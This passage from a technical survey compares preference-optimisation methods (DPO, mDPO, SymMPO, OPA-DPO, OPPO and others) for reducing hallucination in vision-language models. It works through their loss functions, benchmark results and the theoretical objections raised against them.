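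4. If the answer begins with "yes" or "no", swap that word half the time.
5. Compare the result with the preferred answer using a model that measures similarity of meaning. If they are too close, try again. After five failures, let the model write the whole answer freely.

The dispreferred answer therefore keeps the structure and much of the wording of the preferred one. Amirloo and colleagues compared this with GPT-4V's errors, using the same 5,000 questions and preferred answers from POVID:

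| Source of dispreferred answers | POPE | MMHal-Bench (with image) | LLaVA-Bench | Object coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 68.13 |
| GPT-4V's errors | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 71.80 |
| Sentence endings from a noisy image | 88.60 | 2.48 | 84.53 | 75.16 |
| Sentence endings with image tokens hidden | 88.75 | 2.71 | 86.33 | 75.58 |
| The same, generated afresh during training | 88.83 | 2.99 | 85.03 | 74.09 |

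Hiding image tokens gave better LLaVA-Bench scores and object coverage than paying for GPT-4V to write flawed answers. The hallucination rating on MMHal-Bench improved only when the model generated the dispreferred answers during training, so that they reflected its current mistakes. Adding noise to the image worked less well, partly because the model tended to comment on how blurry the image was.

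The method needs no annotator or judge, but it still needs good preferred answers.

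## Preferred answers the model would not have written itself

A correction by GPT-4V or an answer from a stronger model can describe an image well even if the model in training would almost never write it. Researchers call such answers off-policy, and call answers that the reference model would plausibly produce on-policy. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO barely learns from off-policy preferred answers, and that this explains much of the difference between published methods.

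They count an answer $y$ as on-policy if

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q) > \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. Taken literally, this test depends heavily on length. If a model gives every token of a 100-token description a probability of 0.6, the whole description still has a probability of only about $10^{-22}$. In their measurements, Yang and colleagues therefore use the average log-probability per token.

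### A large margin for an answer that never appears

Suppose a preferred description of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −200 under the reference model. Training raises it to −170 and leaves the dispreferred answer's log-probability unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred answer's implicit reward is $0.1 \times 30 = 3$, so the margin is also 3. The pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to $\sigma(-3) \approx 0.05$.

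The description is about ten trillion times as probable as before, but its probability is still about $10^{-74}$. The typical probability per token has risen from 0.14 to 0.18, far below the 0.6 for text that the model might write itself. DPO already treats the pair as mostly learned, even though the model will almost never produce the description.

With the same gain, a short answer's log-probability could rise from −32 to −2, and the model would then write it about one time in seven. The margin and weight are the same in both cases because the loss depends on the change in log-probability, not on its level.

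### Correcting, fine-tuning, then comparing

Yang and colleagues sort earlier methods into three classes:

- Hallucination injection, as in POVID, adds errors to a good answer. The preferred answer may be on-policy if the model saw it during supervised fine-tuning, but the added errors aren't ones the model makes itself.
- Hallucination recognition, as in RLHF-V and HA-DPO, starts from a model's own answer and has a person or a stronger model correct it. The dispreferred answer shows real errors, but the corrected one is often off-policy.
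- Self-evolution, as in RLAIF-V, takes both answers from the model and has a judge choose between them. Both are on-policy, but the better one may still contain hallucinations.

In their comparison of published models, RLAIF-V had much lower hallucination rates than the others, though those models also differ in their data and training. Their own method, On-Policy Alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), aims to combine expert corrections with on-policy training:

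1. The model answers 4,800 image questions. Each comes with a stored good answer, taken from the preferred answers in the RLAIF-V dataset.
2. GPT-4V compares the model's answer with the image and the stored answer, scores each sentence for hallucination and rewrites the false ones with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce both the corrected and the stored answers, for two epochs.
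4. The fine-tuned model becomes the reference model for four epochs of preference training. The corrected and stored answers are preferred over the model's original answer.

In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described a man playing a video game in a living room with a potted plant nearby. GPT-4V changed the plant to a vase of flowers. GPT-4V's feedback on the same image also contained hallucinations, so some errors can enter the preferred answers.

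Before DPO begins, step 3 of OPA-DPO fine-tunes the model on corrections of its own text to make them more probable. Rafailov and colleagues had used the same kind of fine-tuning to prepare a reference model.

To see how far each stage moved the model, Yang and colleagues measured the KL divergence per token on 200 heavily corrected answers. These are the averages:

| Comparison | 7B model | 13B model |
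|---|---|---|
| After DPO without step 3, from the original model | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| After step 3 alone, from the original model | 0.276 | 0.174 |
| After all four steps, from the original model | 0.371 | 0.261 |
| After all four steps, from the model after step 3 | 0.025 | 0.036 |

Without the extra fine-tuning step, DPO left the model close to where it started and hardly changed the log-probabilities of the corrected answers. With it, the 7B model ended up nearly ten times as far from its starting point. But fine-tuning accounts for most of that distance, and the DPO stage itself moved the model no further than it did without fine-tuning. DPO may have moved the model so little partly because OPA-DPO's preference stage used a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of the rate usually recommended for adapters.

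The hallucination rates show more clearly what each stage contributed. The table gives AMBER's hallucination rate (Hal) and object coverage (Cover), both in per cent.

| Training | Hal, 7B | Cover, 7B | Hal, 13B | Cover, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| Preference training without step 3 | 22.6 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning only (step 3) | 23.2 | 52.8 | 21.4 | 54.1 |
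| Both | 11.6 | 47.9 | 12.8 | 48.3 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise the drop from 22.6% to 11.6% when they add the fine-tuning step. For the 7B model, however, preference training removed about as many percentage points without fine-tuning (12.1) as after it (11.6). The effects of the two stages add up, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning made DPO more effective. The 13B results support the theory better, with preference training removing 4.3 points without fine-tuning and 8.6 after it. These figures are somewhat noisy, since the 13B model without fine-tuning did slightly better with half the data, at 25.6%.

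Fine-tuning slightly raised object coverage, but preference training lowered it. Yang and colleagues describe the final models as somewhat conservative, avoiding uncertain statements but leaving out some details.

A model trained with OPA-DPO could get stuck repeating itself. Besides comparing answers, the OPA-DPO loss has a term for image preference pairs, which compare the same answer with an intact and a partly masked image. It also has reward anchors for the preferred answers. With all the terms, 0.6% of the 7B model's AMBER descriptions ended in an endlessly repeated sentence or phrase. Removing the anchors raised this to 6.7%, and removing the image pairs raised it to 15.7%. Giving the image pairs five times their usual weight raised it to 20.8%, even though the hallucination rate fell to 9.3%. Repeating a sentence adds no new objects, so the hallucination rate alone wouldn't reveal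 the problem.

### Can DPO ever learn such an answer?

Yang and colleagues claim that DPO can "never" learn a strictly off-policy answer. The KL divergence in the RLHF objective grows without limit when the policy gives an answer some fixed probability while the reference model's probability for it approaches zero. So the policy could only write answers that the reference model could already write. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument in *P²-DPO* and call learning such answers mathematically impossible.

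This is strictly true only when the reference model's probability is exactly zero. Language models compute token probabilities with a softmax, which never outputs zero, so the penalty is always finite. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy makes the earlier description, with a log-probability of −200, as probable as one at −50 that the model might write itself if the first has a reward $0.1 \times 150 = 15$ higher.

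That is possible in principle, but under the Bradley-Terry model, people would then choose the other description only about three times in ten million. With a more realistic preference, where 90% of people prefer the first description, its reward would be 2.2 higher. That closes only 22 of the 150 points between the log-probabilities, so the optimal policy would still almost never write that description.

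But DPO may not stop at this optimum, because a pair with a single label keeps pushing the margin up. How much the preferred answer's probability rises also depends on the learning rate and the number of updates.

The weight DPO gives a pair starts at 0.5, however improbable the preferred answer, and shrinks only once training has made that answer much more probable than it was. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' further claim that the implicit reward of an off-policy answer goes to infinity, which would reduce the weight to zero.

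The model also doesn't have to reproduce a preferred answer word for word to learn from it. If a correction changes only "blue" to "red", the corrected answer can be off-policy as a whole even if the model would have chosen all the other words anyway. Training can make "red" more probable in that position, and the model may then use it in its own descriptions.

OPA-DPO's results show that DPO can still be useful when the preferred answers are off-policy. DPO without the fine-tuning step reduced the 7B model's hallucination rate from 34.7% to 22.6%, although the corrected answers barely became more probable. Much of this improvement probably came from the dispreferred answers, which the model had written itself, so making their errors less probable could directly change what it wrote. DPO without fine-tuning was less successful on requests with false premises, such as one to describe a girl's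 outfit in a picture of a basketball. In the paper's examples, it generally left the model's absurd replies unchanged, while the full method led the model to point out the mistake.

### Both answers from the model

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids off-policy answers by sampling both answers from the model under the same conditions. The two therefore tend to share a style, so differences in accuracy should stand out more. The method needs only open models as judges, which are weaker than GPT-4V. To make judging easier, it uses a "divide-and-conquer" approach. As Amirloo and colleagues describe it, a judge model checks each statement in an answer separately, and the results are added up into an overall score.

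Yang and colleagues retested the published 7B model and measured an AMBER hallucination rate of 16.2%, compared with 34.7% for LLaVA-1.5. The model had been trained on 16,000 pairs over several rounds.

The main weakness is that the pair can't teach the model something that neither answer gets right. Suppose that the model describes the photograph of the red bus twice:

- "A blue bus is at the kerb and two people are waiting."
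- "A blue bus is at the kerb and three people are waiting."

Suppose two answers begin with the same words, which wrongly call a bus blue, and the judge prefers the first because it correctly counts two people. The shared opening cancels out of the margin, so training doesn't discourage the model from calling the bus blue. If an error appears only in the preferred answer, DPO makes that error more probable.

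Amirloo and colleagues also point out that sampling twice doesn't guarantee a small difference between the answers, which may vary in many ways unrelated to accuracy.

*P²-DPO* instead changes what the model sees, and builds two kinds of pairs without a judge. For the first kind, the method finds the part of the image that the model pays most attention to. The model writes the preferred answer with an enlarged crop of that region alongside the image, and the dispreferred answer with the region partly erased. For the second kind, the dispreferred answer comes from a noisy image. The preferred answer comes from the clean image, with the difference between the two images amplified at each token:

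$$\text{score}(y_t) = (1+\lambda)\, s_{\text{clean}}(y_t) - \lambda\, s_{\text{noisy}}(y_t).$$

Here $s$ is the model's raw score for a token, and $\lambda$ sets the amplification strength. The method considers only tokens that are plausible given the clean image.

Zhang and colleagues took their images and questions from RLHF-V and compared the results with DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections.

| Model | Training | POPE | MMHal-Bench rating | AMBER Hal (%) |
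|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 85.10 | 1.97 | 36.4 |
| | DPO on human corrections | 86.38 | 2.08 | 34.5 |
| | P²-DPO | 87.44 | 2.43 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none | 86.90 | 3.47 | 29.0 |
| | DPO on human corrections | 87.17 | 3.63 | 29.3 |
| | P²-DPO | 88.21 | 3.94 | 24.9 |

The model's own pairs did better on every measure, including on the newer Qwen model. But P²-DPO also changes the loss, adding a term that rewards the model for using the clearer image. In a separate test on LLaVA-1.5, removing that term raised the AMBER rate from 29.3% to 33.1% (lower is better). That is only slightly better than the 34.5% from human corrections, so the model's own pairs explain just part of the improvement.

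The paper also scored how well each set of pairs fits the base model, with negative values indicating a poor fit. RLHF-V's pairs averaged −58.5, while the two kinds of P²-DPO pairs averaged 12.4 and 45.6. The P²-DPO pairs score higher partly because the method discards pairs whose log-probabilities under the base model differ by too much or too little.

### Online and mixed training at Apple

Stored pairs that start on-policy can become off-policy as the model changes, so online DPO replaces them with new answers from the current policy.

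In the version that Amirloo and colleagues tested, LLaVA 1.6-7B wrote new answers during training and the larger LLaVA 1.6-34B judged them. Online DPO used only the images and questions of an existing dataset. Mixed DPO drew a stored pair half the time and a new one the other half:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mixed}} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{stored pair}) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{new pair}),$$

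where $\alpha$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Dataset | Training | POPE | MMHal-Bench (with image) | LLaVA-Bench | Object coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 86.41 | 2.71 | 78.96 | 68.13 |
| POVID | offline | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.63 | 73.48 |
| POVID | online | 86.49 | 2.94 | 82.61 | 68.45 |
| POVID | mixed | 88.03 | 3.10 | 82.75 | 74.53 |
| RLHF-V | offline | 83.86 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 64.26 |
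| RLHF-V | online | 85.40 | 3.27 | 79.66 | 68.13 |
| RLHF-V | mixed | 85.57 | 3.16 | 78.46 | 67.82 |

Small differences on LLaVA-Bench mean little, since the same untrained model scored 80.85 in another of the paper's comparisons.

Training on POVID's stored pairs gave better results for hallucination and object coverage than online training, but online training gave more helpful free-text answers. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that POVID's pairs target hallucination directly, whereas two answers sampled from the model during training may not differ much in that respect. Training on both kinds of pairs kept both advantages. With RLHF-V, online training did much better than offline training on LLaVA-Bench, and adding the stored pairs helped little.

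The source of the preferred answers may explain the contrast. POVID's come from LLaVA's own fine-tuning data, so they are probably close to on-policy for this model, while RLHF-V's are corrections of text from other models. This fits the view that having an on-policy preferred answer matters most, but the comparison can't settle the question because the two datasets differ in many other ways.

Online training also depends on which model acts as the judge. The 34-billion-parameter model agreed with the labels of three existing datasets 91% to 99% of the time, compared with 79% to 93% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model could still improve when it acted as its own judge, but the larger judge gave more consistent gains.

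### New pairs in every round

Making new pairs only once per round takes less compute than online training. In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) train in two rounds. In the first, the preferred answers come from existing datasets and the dispreferred ones are the model's own hallucinated answers. This round mainly makes the model's answers longer.

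In the second round, the updated model writes five answers to each question. A classifier built on Qwen2-VL-7B then estimates the probability that each contains a hallucination. The answer with the lowest probability is preferred and the one with the highest is dispreferred. The method drops the question unless the lowest probability is below 0.5 and the highest is above it.

The classifier learned from 8,400 answers that the text-only model DeepSeek-V3 had labelled by comparing them with reference answers. The classifier also receives a reference answer to each new question, so the method still needs good reference answers.

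With the examples also weighted, two rounds cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate from 61% to 30% on MMHal-Bench and from 34.7% to 13.6% on AMBER. Object coverage fell from 51.6% to 48.6%. To test the effect of on-policy answers, the researchers left out the weighting and replaced the second round's preferred answers with the stored ones. They also tried keeping the questions the classifier would have dropped.

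| Training | Object HalBench, response-level rate (%) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 61 |
| First round only | 48.7 | 50 |
| Second round, preferred answers from the model | 13.7 | 34 |
| Second round, stored preferred answers | 24.3 | 48 |
| Second round without dropping questions | 19.0 | 65 |

This is the most direct evidence here that on-policy preferred answers help, because the questions and dispreferred answers stayed the same. However, the stored answers may differ from the model's own in length and content as well as in probability.

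The paper's theoretical explanation is weaker. It claims that when the model favours a wrong word, training on an off-policy answer never reduces that word's lead over correct words other than the one in the answer. The paper's own update formula implies that the lead can shrink. Suppose two people are waiting for the bus, and the model gives "three" a probability of 0.60, "two" 0.30 and "a" (as in "a couple of people") 0.10. The stored answer says "a couple". One supervised step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.41, 0.28 and 0.31, and a second changes them to 0.25, 0.19 and 0.56. "Three" stays ahead of "two", but its lead shrinks from 0.30 to 0.06, and "a", which is correct, becomes the most probable word.

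### Learning from the model's own errors

The last row of the table shows a danger of on-policy training. When Yu, Xu and colleagues kept all the questions, the model's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose to 65%, from 61% before any preference training. If all five answers to a question contain hallucinations, the least bad one becomes the preferred answer, and DPO makes its errors more probable. Keeping all the questions also adds pairs in which both answers are correct, so errors in the preferred answers may not be the only cause. On Object HalBench, the hallucination rate still fell well below its starting point.

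Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, accept that the preferred answer may contain errors and make sure that the other one contains more. In their method, APASI, the model first describes an image, and this description becomes the preferred answer. The method then makes the dispreferred answer from it:

1. Count which objects tend to appear together in the model's descriptions, and pick one that often accompanies those in this description but isn't mentioned. For a living room with a couch, this might be a dining table.
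2. Choose some of the sentences to replace, favouring later ones, where hallucinations are more common.
3. Begin each replacement with a phrase such as "There is a dining table", and have the model continue it without seeing the image.

After each round of DPO, the updated model generates new pairs. The share of replaced sentences falls from 60% to 40% and then to 20%, so the two answers in each pair become harder to tell apart.

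On LLaVA-1.5-7B, one round with 23,000 images and 20% of sentences replaced cut the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 51.0% to 38.1%. Three rounds cut it to 31.7%, while a single round with 130,000 images cut it to 23.2%. On Qwen2-VL-7B, a single round cut the rate from 44.4% to 23.8%. POPE scores fell slightly on LLaVA-1.5, from 85.9 to between 85.0 and 85.6.

The method depends on the dispreferred answer being worse. When Lu and colleagues removed the opening phrase, the model didn't reliably invent an object, and the hallucination rate after training was 66.7%, higher than before. APASI also checks only whether the description mentions the chosen object, not whether the image contains it. If the living room has a dining table that the model missed, training teaches the model not to mention it.

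Errors in the preferred answers seem to have done little harm. When Lu and colleagues replaced those answers with the dataset's own human-checked or AI-written ones, the rate was still 38.1%.

The way the pairs are built may explain why this differs from the result on MMHal-Bench. APASI replaces only 20% of the sentences in a description, so most of the description's errors appear in both answers and largely cancel out of the margin. Two separately sampled answers often contain different errors, and DPO then reinforces the errors in the preferred one. However, training on APASI's pairs does little to correct the errors the two answers share.

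## When the model learns the preference without using the image

A model can fit its preference pairs without using the images. If the preferred answers tend to be longer, better written or more plausible than the dispreferred ones, the model can learn to favour those features. The DPO loss then falls just as it would if the model had learned to use the images better. *MDPO* (Wang et al.) calls this an unconditional preference because it doesn't depend on what the image shows.

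*Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model shown a photograph of a polar bear and asked whether the bear is white. If the model relies too heavily on text, it answers that the bear is brown, because most bears are.

Suppose a preference pair for this photograph favours "white" over "brown", and the model starts with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.70. Training could make the model respond more strongly to white fur, or it could multiply the odds of "white" by 7.4 for every photograph of a bear. Either change could raise the probability of "white" to 0.76 and lower the loss from 0.693 to 0.598. But the second would also make "white" more likely for photographs of brown bears, for example raising its probability from 0.05 to 0.28.

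Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split a model's preference into two parts that make the problem easier to see:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid m,q)}{\pi(y^- \mid m,q)} = \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid q)}{\pi(y^- \mid q)} + \big[\ell(y^+) - \ell(y^-)\big], \qquad \ell(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid m,q)}{\pi(y \mid q)}.$$

The first term on the right is the preference the model would have with no image, and the bracket is what the image adds. The reward margin is $\beta$ times the increase in the left-hand side since training began, so an increase in either term lowers the loss. Text cues can also keep the model from learning to use the image, because once they have produced a large margin, the pair has little weight in the gradient.

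### Training with the images removed

Wang and colleagues tested this on Bunny-v1.0-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it with DPO on 10,000 pairs from *Silkie*, then repeated the training with all the images removed. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images scored about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

The result is weaker evidence than it first appears. DPO with images raised Bunny's rating only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little improvement that the images could have caused. MMHal-Bench has just 96 questions, so a hallucination rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The paired answers in *Silkie* also differ more in style and length than an answer and a copy in which a person has corrected a few words.

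Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*. They measured the gap in normalised log-probability between accurate and hallucinated answers before and after training. DPO widened the gap by 0.44 when the model was given the image, and by 0.53 when it was given only the text. Taken at face value, the text-only part of the preference accounts for the whole increase, and the image's contribution shrank by 0.09.

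Feng and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of 200 images with those of copies that had the key part removed. In LLaVA, the two sets largely overlapped after DPO. They also overlapped before it, so DPO failed to correct the model's insensitivity to the missing part but didn't create it.

### Comparing two images instead of two answers

Wang and colleagues' remedy, mDPO, adds image preference pairs, in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. With $m$ for the original image and $m^-$ for a damaged copy, the added loss is

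$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid m,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid m^-,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid m^-,q)}\right).$$

If training makes the answer more probable just because of its wording, both terms rise equally and the loss doesn't change. To lower the loss, the model has to make the answer depend on the image. mDPO adds this loss to the ordinary DPO loss and a reward anchor, which keeps the preferred answer from losing probability.

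mDPO damages an image by cropping it at random. The paper gives the crop size as 0–20% of the original, but it is unclear whether that is the portion kept or removed. The cropped image is meant to resemble the original but no longer support the answer.

The main results use the same 10,000 pairs for DPO and mDPO. All rates are percentages.

| Model | Training | MMHal-Bench rating | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, response-level | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
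|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | none | 2.11 | 58 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| | DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| | mDPO | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 2.19 | 57 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| | DPO | 2.14 | 65 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| | mDPO | 2.39 | 54 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

On MMHal-Bench, mDPO's advantage over the untrained LLaVA is about three questions, which could easily be chance. The other two benchmarks use more images and show clearer gains. Bunny's object coverage fell by 8.2 points, so some of its improvement came from saying less about the image. Wang and colleagues call this loss minor. With mDPO, LLaVA's coverage was slightly above its starting level but below the level it reached with DPO.

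Bunny improved most on the twelve MMHal-Bench questions with a false premise, such as those about an object that isn't in the picture. Its average rating on them rose from 0.83 before training to 1.50 with DPO and to 4.17 with mDPO. These questions account for about half of mDPO's lead over DPO in the overall rating. Both methods made the model worse on questions about attributes, where its rating fell from 3.92 to 3.25 with DPO and to 3.08 with mDPO.

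Removing parts of the loss showed that the image pairs matter more than the anchor, but that the two work best together:

| Loss for Bunny-3B | MMHal-Bench rating | Object HalBench, response-level (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 40.3 |
| DPO and image pairs | 2.50 | 34.3 |
| DPO, image pairs and anchor | 2.96 | 27.0 |

The combined gain in rating is more than twice the sum of the separate gains. This may be because the anchor discourages the model from making the preferred answer less probable with the original image. The image loss, like the DPO loss, can fall even when this happens, as long as the answer's probability falls even more with the damaged image. Adding anchors on the dispreferred answer and the damaged image didn't help, and the Object HalBench rate rose to 34.7%.

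### A gap in the theory

The image loss looks like DPO, but the derivation of DPO doesn't support it, because the terms $\beta \log Z(m,q)$ cancel only when both sides have the same image. With two images, as Liu and colleagues show, the difference in reward is

$$r(m,q,y^+) - r(m^-,q,y^+) = u + c, \qquad c = \beta \log Z(m,q) - \beta \log Z(m^-,q),$$

where $u$ is the difference in implicit rewards that mDPO uses. Leaving out $c$ amounts to assuming that it is zero for every pair of images.

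In the bus example, the reward for "red" with the original photograph was 0.1, the sum of an implicit reward of 0.070 and a $Z$ term of 0.030. Suppose a crop removes the bus and no answer about its colour earns any reward. The ideal policy for the cropped image is then the reference model, so both the implicit reward and the $Z$ term are zero. The true rewards for the two images differ by 0.100, but the implicit rewards differ by only 0.070, because the $Z$ terms account for the other 0.030. A policy trained until $u$ reached 0.100 would therefore overshoot. If its outputs for the cropped image stayed the same, the probability of "red" for the original photograph would rise to 0.544 instead of the ideal 0.405.

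In the gradient, $c$ changes only the weight of each pair, which should be $\sigma(-(u+c))$ instead of $\sigma(-u)$. For the bus, the initial weight would be 0.493 instead of 0.500, a negligible difference. If $c$ were 1, the initial weight would be 0.27. Liu and colleagues argue that ignoring $c$ makes the model attend too much to some images and too little to others.

The objection is correct, but its practical importance is unknown. Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real model, and the direction of each update is the same with or without $c$. Because the original image is always labelled as better, the loss keeps pushing $u$ up in either case, so training wouldn't settle at the ideal policy even with the right $c$. mDPO loses the guarantee of having the same optimum as RLHF, but ordinary DPO has that guarantee only under conditions that real training rarely meets.

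Annotators' choices between answers about one photograph also can't show how its rewards compare with another photograph's, because adding a fixed amount to every reward for the first would leave those choices unchanged. mDPO's loss compares rewards across images, so it is best seen as a sensible training rule rather than an estimate of anything annotators expressed.

### Two images, each with its own answer

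Liu and colleagues' alternative, Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization (SymMPO), compares answers again. It takes two similar images, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and a good answer for each, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Each answer is preferred for its own image and dispreferred for the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sym}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m_1,q,y_1) - \hat r(m_1,q,y_2)\big) - \log \sigma\big(\hat r(m_2,q,y_2) - \hat r(m_2,q,y_1)\big).$$

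Each term involves only one image, so $Z$ cancels. The symmetry also penalises preferences based only on text, which can never lower this loss. Suppose the model learns to favour $y_1$ by a margin of 2 whatever the image shows. In ordinary DPO, the loss on the first pair would fall from 0.693 to 0.127. Here the second term also rises to 2.127, raising the total from 1.386 to 2.254.

The method chooses the second image by searching the dataset for the one whose CLIP vector is closest to the first image's. In one example, both images show people at a dining table, and the question is how they know each other. One answer mentions two men and a woman, and the other mentions two men, a woman and a child.

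A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, captions each image. The text-only model DeepSeek-V3 then compares the trained model's answers with the caption and writes a good answer from the claims that agree with the caption. For the ordinary DPO pairs, DeepSeek-V3 also writes a bad answer from the claims that don't agree. The full loss adds anchors for both good answers and a term that keeps the two margins similar.

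Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on the same 21,400 image questions:

| Model | Training | MMHal-Bench rating | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (%) | Object HalBench, response-level (%) | AMBER yes/no accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | none | 2.26 | 56.2 | 56.5 | 71.8 |
| | DPO | 2.44 | 49.0 | 12.9 | 71.3 |
| | mDPO | 2.71 | 50.0 | 19.9 | 80.6 |
| | SymMPO | 2.89 | 42.7 | 19.5 | 82.6 |
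| 13B | none | 2.16 | 59.4 | 51.2 | 71.3 |
| | DPO | 2.65 | 45.8 | 15.4 | 69.2 |
| | mDPO | 2.93 | 43.8 | 20.9 | 83.8 |
| | SymMPO | 3.01 | 39.6 | 20.4 | 84.9 |

The largest difference is on AMBER's yes/no questions, where DPO didn't improve accuracy, while the two methods that use a second image raised it by 9 to 14 points. DPO did raise the 7B model's F1 score, from 74.5 to 82.6. But AMBER's F1 treats "no" as the positive class, so the model may just have started saying "no" more often, which would be an unconditional preference.

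The ranking reverses for detailed descriptions. Plain DPO had the lowest hallucination rate on Object HalBench with both models, although it had barely improved results on that benchmark in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Liu and colleagues suspect that the captions used to build their preference pairs miss fine details, which would matter most for long descriptions. But all three methods used pairs built the same way, so this doesn't fully explain why plain DPO did better than the other two.

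SymMPO's lead over mDPO can't confirm the objection about $Z$, because SymMPO also gives the model a second image with its own answer. Removing the symmetric loss lowered the 7B model's MMHal-Bench rating from 2.89 to 2.53. Removing the margin term or the anchors lowered it more, to 2.40 and 2.39 respectively. Without the symmetric loss, the Object HalBench hallucination rate improved slightly, from 19.5% to 18.1%.

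### Choosing the second image

If the second image is too different from the first, the model can tell them apart without learning much about the details. If it is too similar, the answer is still correct for both. When Wang and colleagues replaced the crop with an unrelated image, Bunny's hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 27.0% to 40.7%. Larger crops of 20–50% gave 33.7%, and a standard set of mild image alterations gave 32.3%.

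According to Liu and colleagues, modality-fair preference optimisation (2024) also keeps the answer fixed but adds noise to the image. The objection about $Z$ therefore applies to it too.

Feng and colleagues' PEA-DPO chooses more carefully which part of the image to remove. It masks a random 9% of the image, repeats this 30 times, and keeps the copy whose CLIP vector is least like the original's. Since every mask has the same size, that copy has probably lost the most important content. Feng and colleagues compared this with simpler kinds of damage on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

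| Damaged image | MMHal-Bench rating | AMBER Hal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 9% masked, chosen with CLIP | 3.03 | 10.3 |
| completely black | 2.90 | 12.3 |
| random crop | 2.69 | 11.3 |
| 30% of blocks masked | 2.64 | 14.1 |
| rotated by 10 to 80 degrees | 2.47 | 12.5 |

Black images did surprisingly well here, but in Liu and colleagues' comparison, black and cropped images were the worst choices for both mDPO and SymMPO. The best way to corrupt the image seems to depend on the rest of the method.

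The version of PEA-DPO in these experiments also drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, $h(m,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)/|y|$. Its image loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = \max\big(0,\ 4.5 - [h(m,y^+) - h(m^-,y^+)]\big).$$

Unlike DPO's loss, this one falls to zero at a fixed target, but the target is extreme. To reach a difference of 4.5, the typical token probability must be 90 times lower when 9% of the image is masked. A token with a probability of 0.6 would have to fall below 0.007, even if the masked area had nothing to do with it. The image loss has a weight of only 0.2, but for most answers it probably never reaches zero.

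Zou and colleagues' method, Oriented Pickup Preference Optimization (OPPO), adds an image that is better than the original. They noticed that a model's attention often falls on the right part of an image even when its answer is wrong. Enlarging that part raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA from 49.3% to 58.1% without any training. OPPO therefore uses three versions of each image: one with the attended region enlarged ($m^{\text{s}}$), the original, and one with heavy noise ($m^{\text{w}}$). With $\hat r$ for the implicit reward of the preferred answer, and leaving out separate $\beta$ values for the two comparisons, the loss is

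$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m^{\text{s}}) - \hat r(m)\big) - \log \sigma\big(\hat r(m) - \hat r(m^{\text{w}})\big).$$

The first term lowers the answer's probability with the original image, and the second raises it. At the start of training, the two effects cancel exactly if $\beta$ is the same in both. OPPO therefore relies on its other losses, including ordinary DPO, to raise the answer's probability with the original image, which is the one the model will see in use. Still, removing the three-image loss raised LLaVA-NeXT's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 4.3% to 9.0%. Deliberately enlarging the wrong regions gave 7.5%, so the choice of region matters.

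Zou and colleagues also tested whether image pairs help newer models. The table shows the average of the hallucination rates on MMHal-Bench and AMBER, in per cent:

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 45.2 | 24.3 |
| DPO | 50.1 | 42.1 | 23.7 |
| mDPO | 44.9 | 34.6 | 24.0 |
| OPPO | 33.5 | 32.8 | 22.3 |

On Qwen2.5-VL, mDPO did no better than DPO, and even OPPO removed only 2 points. Newer models may already use the image well enough that such pairs add little, or the training may have been too weak to change them. The figure for mDPO on LLaVA-1.5 may be too high, because it includes a rate of 65.2% on MMHal-Bench, where Wang and colleagues had reported 54%.

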